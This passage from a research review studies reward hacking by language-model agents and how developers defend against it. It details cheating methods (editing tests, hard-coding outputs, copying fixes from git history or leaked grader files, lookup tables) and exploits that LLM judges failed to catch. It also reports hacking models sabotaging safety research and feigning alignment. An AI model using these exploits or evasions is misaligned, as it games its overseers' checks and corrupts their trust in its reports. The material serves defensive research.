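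where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and each improvement is in standard deviations of its own reward. If the quantity in brackets is positive, the policy has improved on the base.

If a model passes half its tests, its score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and cheating every time would raise the score by one standard deviation. With r = 0.9 and an exploit of base probability 0.0001, the penalty would be about 44 standard deviations, so the exploit wouldn't be worth using. Always giving the kind of passing answer the model already gives half the time would raise the score just as much, with a penalty of only about 0.44 standard deviations.

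The paper's other change is to compare the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. With no penalty, training on the proxy, which prioritized the cost of insulin, reduced the true reward from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands). The usual KL penalty on actions kept it at −73.4, while the χ² penalty on situations and actions raised it to −47.6. Training on the true reward reached −43.4.

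The gain was much smaller for a language model trained on human preferences. Its true reward was 16.94 under χ² and 16.81 under KL, compared with 16.37 for the base model. The comparison also uses each method's best penalty strength, which a developer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess.

All these limits restrict a correct repair that the base model finds once in 10,000 attempts exactly as much as an equally rare exploit. Developers train models on hard problems to make such repairs common. A limit strict enough to exclude the exploit would also exclude the repair, unless the developer could tell them apart. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar argument against agents that optimise less strongly when they act, on the grounds that the safety gained probably wouldn't justify the lost performance.

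The same document is more favourable to limiting the planning horizon. If no training update depends on outcomes beyond a short period, the model has no incentive to set up an exploit over many steps. One experiment it cites combined short horizons with approval feedback and avoided multi-step reward hacking in a coding task. Limiting the horizon requires only a class-level prediction, but an exploit that is rewarded within a single step could still work.

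### Giving permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting asks for the bad behaviour during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the training prompts and remove it when people use the model. If the prompt explains why the model is cheating, the model should be less likely to learn to cheat when it isn't asked to. The example instruction specifies a kind of exploit, though not the particular values to hard-code.

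In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) aimed instead to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, a form of emergent misalignment. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Of the remedies tested, inoculation prompting prevented this most reliably, though the models still hacked their training environments.

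Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with faulty tests that a correct program would fail. The model could hack the tests by quitting before they ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Every model that learned to hack eventually did so almost all the time. Without inoculation, these models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment, while with it they scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

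The added instruction was general. It told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". But the system prompt also hinted at the available exploits, with or without this addition. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their models such hints too. A discussion on the page of Jose's *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026) lists three: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before the checks, and altering the test report. So neither experiment shows that the general permission works for an exploit the developer doesn't know about. A better test would omit the hints and let the model find the exploit itself.

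Replications have also had mixed results. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of models that learned to hack without inoculation. The researchers suggest that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. The experiment used one model and one environment, but it suggests that such a method should not be judged by what the model says about cheating.

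### General and specific wording

Other work in 2026 suggests that general wording often isn't enough. Jose found that simple prompts that prevent misalignment in toy experiments don't scale, and Jose and Stastny cite his post as evidence that complex traits need specific prompts. Jose concludes that if a developer has "only a general idea" of what to prevent, inoculation may be no better than other changes to the training signal. He applies the same caution to recontextualisation, a closely related method that also changes the context in which a model learns a behaviour.

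One likely reason is that the prompt has to produce the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts which elicit a trait more strongly also inoculate against it better. Many of the paper's own prompts failed to elicit the unwanted trait, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. A developer can hardly write a prompt requesting an exploit that neither the developer nor the model has thought of, although a general permission might still cover it when the model finds it later.

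One proposed alternative to inoculation prompting is a small set of additional weights that carry the unwanted trait during training. The summary post *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* says that these also work for traits that are hard to elicit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written description with a label whose meaning the model learns. After training with this label, two of the three models hard-coded tests far less often than they did after training with one of the ordinary prompting methods. Every method failed on the third model, because its base model already hard-coded tests almost every time it was asked to. Developers using these methods may not have to find the right words, but they still have to know which trait to put into the weights or the label.

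Inoculation can also suppress traits that the developer wants. If every training example carries the same prompt, the model may show what it learned only when that prompt is present. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026), found that varying the prompt's wording restored the wanted trait but also brought back more of the unwanted one. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from the change in prompt.

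### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation with other remedies in an environment where they could measure cheating exactly. The model has to write an expression that uses each of the given numbers once and equals a target. It can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test, so it can pass by changing the numbers or the target, or by making the test always return true. An attempt counts as reward hacking if it passes the test but the arithmetic is wrong.

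Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these happened to contain cheating, and the filter kept them because they passed the test. After this training and the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems, although Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. The Qwen model nearly always altered the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the target. The examples seem to have taught a particular exploit as well as a willingness to cheat.

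Khalifa and colleagues tried four kinds of remedy on the Qwen model, and all of them brought cheating below 20%:

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Effect on honest success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that forbids changing the tests | A class of exploit | Fell to zero with the strict wording, about 40% with the milder one |
| Inoculation prompt | That a loophole exists and how to ask for it | Fell early, then partly recovered |
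| Penalty for detected cheating | A class of exploit and a way to detect it | Kept improving |
| Removing cheats from the example solutions | The correct answers | About 78%, the highest |

The penalty reduced the reward for a cheat by up to 75%, so a detected cheat still earned more than an honest failure. Even so, it lowered cheating on other coding tests. On HumanEval, where models cheated by hard-coding the visible tests rather than by editing files, cheating fell from 38% to 15% of passing solutions. In Countdown-Code, a simple comparison of the files before and after each attempt detects both ways of cheating, since a model can't cheat without changing something it shouldn't. The same comparison would have missed hard-coded answers on HumanEval, so the penalty reduced, but didn't eliminate, an exploit that its detector couldn't have caught.

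Removing the cheating solutions beforehand worked best. Nobody needed to know how o4-mini had cheated, because checking the arithmetic identified the bad solutions. Most software tasks have no such exact check. Where one exists but is impractical to run on every training attempt, a developer can still run it once on the examples.

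## Can an environment be hardened against exploits nobody has listed?

A developer can harden an environment by patching one exploit or by making a structural change that removes what a whole class of exploits depends on. For the falsified timer on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues suggest either checking that the timing function is intact or moving the timing into a separate process that the agent can't modify. The check catches the kind of tampering its author had in mind, while the separate process also stops tampering that nobody has thought of, provided the agent can't reach it.

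Patches and structural changes differ in degree, since a patch may block more than the exploit that prompted it and a structural change may have gaps. A defender who finds and patches exploits may therefore gain some protection against those the search missed. Several experiments in 2026 measured this protection.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues started from their audit, which had found 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks hackable. The attacking models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, passed the verifiers 4,848 times, and a language-model judge classed 75% of these passes as cheating. The researchers checked 49 of the environments by hand and found no false positives. Many of the hackable tasks had several unrelated exploits, so one round of patching wouldn't be enough. Similar exploits also recurred across tasks, so a fix for one could help with others.

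Their method, the hacker-fixer loop, uses three language-model agents. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, the fixer edits the verifier, and the solver tries to do the task honestly. Before the loop begins, the solver gets up to four tries at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it can't pass. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Attack.** The hacker gets up to three tries, and before each new one it sees summaries of those that failed. If all three fail, the loop ends and the task counts as robust against that hacker.
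2. **Patch.** The fixer reads the successful attack and the verifier's source code, then edits a copy of the verifier to block the attack. It can also rule that the attempt was an honest solution, and three such rulings in a row end the loop.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task under the edited verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the patch goes, and the fixer gets the record of the failure for the next round.

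Without the last step, the fixer could stop all cheating by writing a verifier that rejects everything. A run has at most ten rounds, not counting rounds used only to share fixes between tasks.

Zhong and colleagues made two additions to widen the search. One lets the hacker read the verifier's source code, which the agents that later face the verifier can't do. On one KernelBench task, hackers with this access twice thought of slowing down the reference program, while hackers without it never did in 49 attempts. The trick works whether or not the agent has seen the source, so a patch against it also protects against agents that haven't. The hacker loses this access for the last two of the ten rounds, to test whether the verifier holds up under realistic conditions.

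The other addition is a shared pool of fixes. All KernelBench tasks use the same grading program, so an exploit that falsifies the timer works on every task, and without the pool a hundred fixers would each have to work out the same repair. With it, a fixer can submit a repair to the common code, and the fixers on other tasks adopt it. If a task spends one round adopting other tasks' fixes, the loop runs that task's own hacker against it in the next round.

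### Why KernelBench and Terminal Bench differ

The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. To test whether the defences would stop a stronger attacker, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7. In one test, they gave the attacker a description of a publicly documented exploit that they had kept out of the loop. KernelBench had 15 of these, discovered by people and by several companies' models, and Terminal Bench had eight, all devised by people. In the other test, they told the attacker to cheat but not how. The table gives the success rates of these attacks and the share of honest solutions that the verifiers accepted.

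| Test | KernelBench, before → after | Terminal Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Documented exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Attacks without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Attacks without hints, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% → 0% | not tested |
| Honest solutions accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 98% | 76.1% → 65.2% |

The KernelBench figures come from a single task, multiplying square matrices, although all 100 tasks share the same verifier code. They also depend on a repair that the researchers made after the loop ended, because the final verifier rejected every honest solution in the test. To save money, the researchers had used the benchmark's fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never uses the standard way of loading custom graphics code, which the task instructions recommend, so it still passed when the fixers blocked this method along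 with the exploits.

The researchers then showed the fixer one rejected solution and asked it to loosen the verifier as little as possible. This restored the honest pass rate to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and the test attacks still failed. But the same loosening of the fifth-round verifier raised the success rate of Gemini's attacks without hints from 0% to 61%, so most of that version's apparent security had come from rules that also stopped honest work.

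When the loop ran without verifier access or the shared pool, it stopped after two rounds because the hacker could find no more exploits. Gemini could still carry out 52% of the attacks based on documented exploits, and Claude succeeded exactly as often as with no hardening. A hacker's failure to find exploits is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Adding the pool alone cut Gemini's success rate to 6%, and adding verifier access alone cut it to 2%.

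With both additions, the hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, including rounds for sharing fixes, but the held-out attacks had all failed since the eighth. The patches evidently blocked more than the exploits that had prompted them, partly because several of the surviving fixes were structural. The final verifier runs the agent's program and the reference program in separate processes, saves clean copies of important functions before it loads the agent's code, and picks random inputs that the agent can't predict. It contains contributions from 13 tasks, which did not include the task the researchers tested it on.

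Terminal Bench tasks have much less in common. Each has its own tests, and the pool could improve only the standard code around them. The documented exploits are also hard to patch from inside the environment, because in each one the agent tampers with something the verifier later relies on to run its tests. A fixer can add a check for tampering, but a check that runs on the same system may rely on other programs that the agent has altered. After hardening, the most effective of the eight exploits still succeeded in 73% of attempts, down from 87%.

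Running the verifier in an isolated sandbox (a closed-off part of a computer) should help with all eight. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that a later hacker-fixer loop did this and reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. That drop is much larger than the one Zhong and colleagues achieved, but the two experiments used different attackers, and the later figures don't separate the effect of the isolation from that of the patches.

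Hardening also made Terminal Bench reject about one in seven of the honest solutions that used to pass. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added tests that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. These tests stopped agents from faking a successful result, but they also rejected valid solutions that changed the quantity the model minimises. In training, rejecting them would teach the agent to avoid a correct approach.

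Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the verifier alone. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Knowing that an agent might skip the overwriting doesn't help, because the verifier has no evidence to check. The evaluator would have to redesign the set-up to give the verifier access to the underlying disk.

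Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the loop misses any exploit outside the hacker's repertoire, and that some of the human exploits took creative leaps that agents don't yet make. They think this limitation matters less when the hacker and the model in training belong to the same generation, because the two will tend to find the same exploits. Overlap of this kind reduced the risk in the earlier calculation with 20 flaws. The argument is plausible, but the KernelBench experiment didn't test it. The attackers there wrote their programs once, without feedback, and the researchers scored the same programs against each version of the verifier. A model in training gets a score after every attempt and can learn from it.

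### Restricting what the agent can reach

A defender can also close off parts of an environment without first searching for exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested this with 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and finding faults in logs. In the ordinary version of each environment, the agent could read some of the grader's files because they were stored beside the task files, which the paper describes as common in public benchmarks. The hardened version reduced file access, protected the files that affect grading, and rejected any output in an unexpected format. It also checked each step and randomised intermediate results.

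The models were not told to cheat, but they used an exploit in 6.5% of runs. Hardening the environment lowered that share to 0.8% and barely changed the success rate, which went from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting files and requiring stricter formats reduced exploits by 41.5% without the other changes, and restricting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%.

In one of the tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records. It found a folder left over from grading, which contained a file listing those records, and copied the list. In the hardened environment, which didn't include the folder, o3 did the task honestly. To remove the folder, a defender has to know that grading files don't belong in the environment, but doesn't have to predict which files an agent will open or how it will use them.

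The 0.8% may be too low. The benchmark detects exploits with fixed rules for six known categories, so it could miss an unfamiliar exploit, though a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no exploits. The models are also fairly old, with Claude Opus 4.5 among the most recent. Exploit rates rose for every model on harder versions of the tasks with the same opportunities to cheat, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models may therefore begin to exploit a flaw they ignore on easy tasks when the honest solution takes more work.

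### When the tests accept wrong answers

Isolation doesn't stop a wrong program from passing weak tests, because the agent doesn't have to touch the verifier. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* measured how often this is possible on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model wrote patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and the audit ran each passing patch and the reference fix on extra inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks had a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8%.

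Here too, the number of flaws found depended heavily on who looked for them. The higher figure overstates the danger in training, because the attacker could see the first 30 lines of the reference fix. Without those lines, it reached 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may also be a valid alternative. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, put the Claude Sonnet 4 figure at 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the supposed exploits were the correct fix.

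The audit also examined data already used to train a model. SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts at tasks from a collection called SWE-smith, whose builders had kept each attempt because it passed its tests. The audit ran 873 of the resulting patches beside the reference fixes. In 19.4% of cases the results differed on an input that the bug report described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned the answers from a table. Many of the others may have been ordinary mistakes, but training would have reinforced them too.

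Repairing such tests automatically proved harder than finding the flaws. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of them failed on the reference solution. In one run, a model used as a judge rated seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The audit then required every new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Each of these tests targets a known wrong patch, so the result doesn't show how well they would stop a new one.

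Careful human work leaves gaps too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attacked a sample of 100 tasks, once without access to the tests and once with it, and found exploits in 23 of them.

The audit's most general check corrupts the correct output for a task in standard ways, such as adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values, and tests whether the verifier still accepts it. The verifiers for five of 40 scientific tasks accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One-shot attacks had missed all five, and an agent given an hour per task had failed on the four it finished. To use the check, a defender needs to know roughly what a wrong answer looks like, but not how an agent might come to submit one. The check can't reveal tampering or leaked answers because it examines only what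 the verifier accepts.

### Hardening during large training runs

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The researchers audited their 147 environments before training began, but during training they still had to make 305 fixes in 114 of the repositories that hold the environments' code. The fixes addressed crashes, wrong grades and broken tasks as well as reward hacking. The most widespread leak, in 60 environments, came from feedback or error messages that contained reference answers or other grading material.

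Many kinds of problem first appeared in the agents' attempts rather than in a review of the code. It is hard to say how many a more thorough audit beforehand would have caught. But Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model in training is the most thorough auditor, which fits the earlier finding that a weak hacker can stop finding new exploits while many remain.

The auditors repeated the audit every one to three days, each time on at least tens of thousands of sessions. Some checks looked for known signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. Others needed no list of exploits. For example, if many sessions ended with exactly the same score, the auditors suspected that a constant answer was earning points. They also rebuilt the three highest-scoring submissions in each environment and examined what those submissions did.

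For the repairs, they assumed that an agent could alter anything inside its sandbox, and preferred changes that would hold even then. Each of these removes some exploits and leaves others open:

| Structural change | What it stops | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reference answers on a separate server | Reading stored answers | Answers in feedback or online |
| Enforce network rules outside the sandbox | Downloads from forbidden sites | Answers on permitted sites |
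| Generate new test cases for each submission | Stored answers to known cases | Passing the work to an existing program |
| Give guesses no credit on average | Constant and random answers | Leaked answers |

In one environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. A patch made the grader rename variables and change the spacing in its test programs, to catch compilers that merely stored the answers. An agent got around this by storing each answer under a label that didn't depend on names or spacing. Its table worked on all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, against 289 for the best honest compiler. The researchers then altered the programs more deeply, and the table failed on 98.6% of them. They regard new programs for each submission as the only complete fix.

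A little algebra illustrates the rule about guesses. In one environment, the task was to write a program that tells valid cryptographic data from invalid data. The score was the share of valid cases the program accepted times the share of invalid cases it rejected. A program that accepts everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, but one that accepts at random with probability p, without looking at the data, scores p(1 − p) on average, which is a quarter of the marks when p is one half.

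For this kind of task, Zarov and colleagues recommend a score called Youden's J:

J = v + w − 1.

A program that accepts at random has v = p and w = 1 − p on average, so J is zero whatever p is. The formula makes every guessing strategy of this type worthless, including those no agent has tried, but it does not stop an agent that has found the answers.

A structural defence also has to work as intended. In a task that called for a server written entirely in Rust, an agent's Rust program started a second server written in Python. The environment had a sandbox to prevent this, but the sandbox never turned on, and the grader ran the submission without it. The researchers now inspect the source and the build process before running anything. They also had to fix 23 environments in which the grader had blocked legitimate programs or hidden their results.

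Xiaomi did more of its work before training. Its developers removed later history, build logs and old caches from the coding environments, cut off the network, and told the agents not to look for existing solutions. The hack agent described earlier then found many routes that the clean-up had missed. The developers closed these but, according to *MiMo-V2.6*, kept auditing throughout training because the model might discover exploits that the hack agent hadn't. If a grader confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, the attempt lost its reward.

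The share of attempts with confirmed cheating stayed below 2%. This suggests that a long search beforehand is worthwhile, but the figure covers only what Xiaomi's own grader could confirm, and there is no comparable run without the search. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so up to about 500 per step could have involved confirmed cheating. Removing the rewards for those attempts was therefore an important part of the defence.

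### The repository-history leak returns

By the time of these training runs, the SWE-bench leak was public, and anyone building coding environments could have known the class of exploit and where to look. Zarov and colleagues still found later commits, including the published fix, in two other collections of tasks, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE. In 519 of 2,698 tasks from a MiMo coding environment, the finished code was on another branch of the repository. These may not be the tasks that Xiaomi cleaned for its own run. The developers of Maco-RL encountered the same leak in their environments. Some of the collections may be older than the SWE-bench report, but their later users still had to find the leak again.

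The usual way to keep agents from finding answers in the version history is to delete all commits later than the current one, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench. This wouldn't have worked for SWE-smith, because the answer was in the current commit. SWE-smith's builders made each task by putting a bug into working code, but didn't commit the change, so an agent could restore the correct code with an ordinary command. A defender who predicts that agents will exploit the version history still has to work out which part of it holds the answer in a given task.

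After Zarov and colleagues removed the leaked history from OpenSWE, 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. In another collection of sessions, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores. This looks like Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy in a real training run, although the researchers don't say how many agents had used downloads before the history was removed.

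Zarov and colleagues couldn't cut off the agent's internet connection, because some tasks need outside software. Instead, they used a filter outside the sandbox that permits or refuses particular sites and pages. The filter also needed rules for individual tasks, because the permitted software libraries sometimes offered later versions of the project that the agent was supposed to repair. Zarov and colleagues sum up the lesson as "Close the property, not the symptom", but in this case they still had to find out where each task's answer might be available.

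Gui tested how models behave when the environment contains no answers to find. The 20 tasks came from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and were hard enough to make cheating likely. The environment had no later git history and no network access. Nearly every model still tried to recover an answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the visible history first, then git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk.

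These attempts failed, so the hardening worked. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers. If so, hardening one environment protects its scores but doesn't make the model less likely to look for a leak in the next one.

No environment can remove the answers a model remembers from its original training. Zarov and colleagues had agents bet on past cricket matches. The agents won 61.8% of their bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%, and the researchers suspect that the model remembered some of the results. In a simulation of storm insurance, the researchers altered the historical storms so that the model couldn't recognise the seasons.

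## Can a monitor catch an exploit it was never told about?

Hardening usually leaves some exploits open, so developers also monitor what agents do. The monitor is often a language-model judge that reads a record of the agent's work and rates how suspicious it is. A developer can prompt the judge to look for cheating without giving it a list of exploits, but it may miss an exploit that nobody has described to it.

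*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a case of the repository-history leak. An early evaluation of the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated SWE-bench containers that still held the later commits, and the model looked up fixes there. The researchers asked a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, whether one of the model's `git log` commands was suspicious. The judge rated it non-suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step", but flagged it immediately when they added a description of the known exploit.

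This is only one example, and the judge's first answer was reasonable, since programmers often read a project's history. The command is suspicious only if the history contains the fix. The judge may have lacked that information rather than the ability to recognise cheating. A developer who knew the fix was there could have deleted the history.

### How well judges recognise cheating

Judges did much better in an earlier experiment. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. Seven language models judged the solutions of two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On the 145 unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The oldest judge, GPT-3.5, missed four cases of cheating.

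The other nine problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the task. Every judge missed two or three cases on these problems, although the researchers consider most of GPT-5's errors debatable. The agents also cheated far more often on them. Codex hard-coded test answers in four of the nine, compared with one of the 145 unambiguous problems.

The good results rest on only 12 cases of cheating. Apart from some spot checks, people reviewed only the solutions that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, so an exploit that every automatic check missed would probably have counted as honest work. Most of the cheating was also of a familiar kind, visible in the finished code. The experiment shows that judges recognise hard-coded answers, but gives little evidence about whether they would catch exploits that nobody has seen before.

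Gabor and colleagues also tried held-out tests, which the agent never sees. These need no list of exploits either, since a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should fail on new ones. The held-out tests added little to the judges' verdicts. Some legitimate programs failed one because they missed an edge case, and three of Claude Code's programs passed every test without solving the problem in general.

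Bercovich and colleagues had a much larger sample of cheating, the 3,632 hacks in *Terminal Wrench*. They asked GPT-5.4 to score these and 2,352 honest solutions for suspiciousness. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random hack gets a higher score than a random honest solution. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. GPT-5.4 reached 0.97 when it could read the agent's full reasoning, and 0.92 when it saw only the agent's actions and their results.

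That looks like a small loss, but AUC averages over all possible thresholds. A developer has to choose one, and the difference is larger at a threshold that flags 5% of honest attempts:

| What the judge sees | AUC | Hacks caught when 5% of honest attempts are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning with mentions of hacking removed | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions only | 0.92 | 44% |

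False alarms are a serious problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts are hacks. A judge that sees only the actions would catch 44 of them and flag 495 honest attempts, so about one flag in twelve would be right. The figures for full reasoning may also be too favorable, because these agents were told to cheat and may have discussed it more openly than an agent that cheats unprompted.

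A stricter test is to leave an exploit out of the judge's instructions. Kezendirane (2026) did this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* with a simulated office task. The agent has to match orders with delivery records, and its score is the share of orders on its list that it marks complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. The judge's instructions described both exploits.

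They didn't mention a third way to raise the score, which is to add orders that aren't part of the task. If an agent has completed two of four required orders, its score is 2/4, or 50%. Adding two easy orders and completing them raises the score to 4/6, or 67%, with no progress on the task.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, caught all ten scripted examples of the two known exploits but none of the five examples of the third, and it missed all 25 in a repeat of the experiment. One version of its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without corresponding real progress, which covers the third exploit. Gemini usually described the extra orders accurately but classed the attempt as an unfinished task.

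A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 new examples and none of 25 similar honest attempts. However, its explanations described actions the agent hadn't taken, so it probably didn't recognise the exploit. A program with two fixed rules caught every instance of the two known exploits but, by design, couldn't catch the third.

Kezendirane used scripted examples and a cheap judge, and a stronger judge might have caught the exploit. The exploit was also a borderline case, because the agent did real work on the extra orders. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a general definition of cheating is enough to catch an exploit, even when the judge can see everything the agent did.

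A monitor may be more likely to catch an unfamiliar exploit if it can compare sessions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested judges on 517 coding sessions with exploits from 54 categories. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when it judged each session separately and 63% when it could compare sessions. An exploit that looks routine on its own may be easier to notice when compared with the work of agents that didn't use it.

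### Comparing groups of agents

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, relies entirely on comparison and doesn't try to decide what counts as cheating. It takes records from two or more groups of agents, such as different models on the same benchmark, and looks for actions that are common in one group and rare in the others. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason, leaving out the names of files and projects.
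2. Another model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, so that similar actions have similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm uses these numbers to place the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. The tool highlights the areas where one group is unusually concentrated, and a person reads a few of the actions there.

The highlighting depends on a simple difference. If there are K groups and f_g(p) is the estimated density of group g's actions at point p on the map, the density difference is

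Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ f_g′(p),

where the sum runs over all the other groups g′. If three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point, the difference for the first model is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, so the area stands out. If all three have a density of 0.30, the difference is zero.

The researchers used the tool to find a new flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes the code from a software library and asks agents to rewrite it. When they compared 15 models, they saw an unusual cluster of commands from MiniMax-M2.5 that read the project's git history. The history still contained the original code, and the model had been copying it.

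The benchmark's maintainers removed the history and evaluated the affected models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All these scores are close to multiples of 1/16, which suggests the test had only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and the others two fewer each. Chance differences between runs could then explain part of the smaller drops.

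The tool highlighted the cluster without anyone having to suspect the history. But a person still had to recognise the commands as cheating, which was probably easier because the SWE-bench leak was already public.

To measure how much reviewing the tool saves, the researchers had it rank each group's actions, with distinctive and varied ones first. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching a confirmed exploit. They did this for Commit0, the iQuest records and ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

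| Records | Share of actions that are confirmed exploits | First exploit with Hodoscope | First exploit in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (MiniMax-M2.5) | 17.3% | 1st | 6th |
| ImpossibleBench (GPT-5) | 1.1% | 4th | 91st |
| SWE-bench (iQuest) | 3.3% | 3rd | 29th |

The tool therefore reduces the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Processing the 11,855 actions in the iQuest comparison cost about $35. But these figures cover only the search for the first exploit. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, the 20 actions the tool ranked first contained little more than one confirmed exploit on average.

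The comparison between groups mattered most on ImpossibleBench. Without it, a reviewer would reach the first exploit at the 62nd action instead of the 4th, while the results for the other two barely changed. The researchers could compare GPT-5's work on impossible tasks there with its work on the original, solvable ones. A developer looking for an unknown flaw won't usually have a clean version of the same environment. Comparing a new model with an older one is more practical, but works only if the older model doesn't use the exploit.

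An exploit that every model uses equally often is therefore hard to find this way. An exploit that appears in only a few sessions is also hard to find, because it may not form a visible cluster. The tool may also miss exploits whose steps look ordinary. If an agent hides a hard-coded answer in an otherwise normal edit, the summary may describe it only as a change to a source file. However, the tool did find clusters of special-casing on ImpossibleBench.

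Describing known exploits to a judge can make it better or worse at detecting cheating. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a judge's general instructions to look for cheating. The examples raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC from 0.62 to 0.68 but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.97 to 0.93. At the threshold that flags 5% of honest attempts, GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples made the stronger judge focus on particular exploits at the expense of its own reasoning.

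So knowing the exploit doesn't always improve a judge, and a strong judge can do well with general instructions. But those instructions prohibited modifying tests, which was one of the main ways to cheat. GPT-5.4-mini's high score therefore doesn't show that it would recognise an unfamiliar exploit.

### Measuring how early the reward is available

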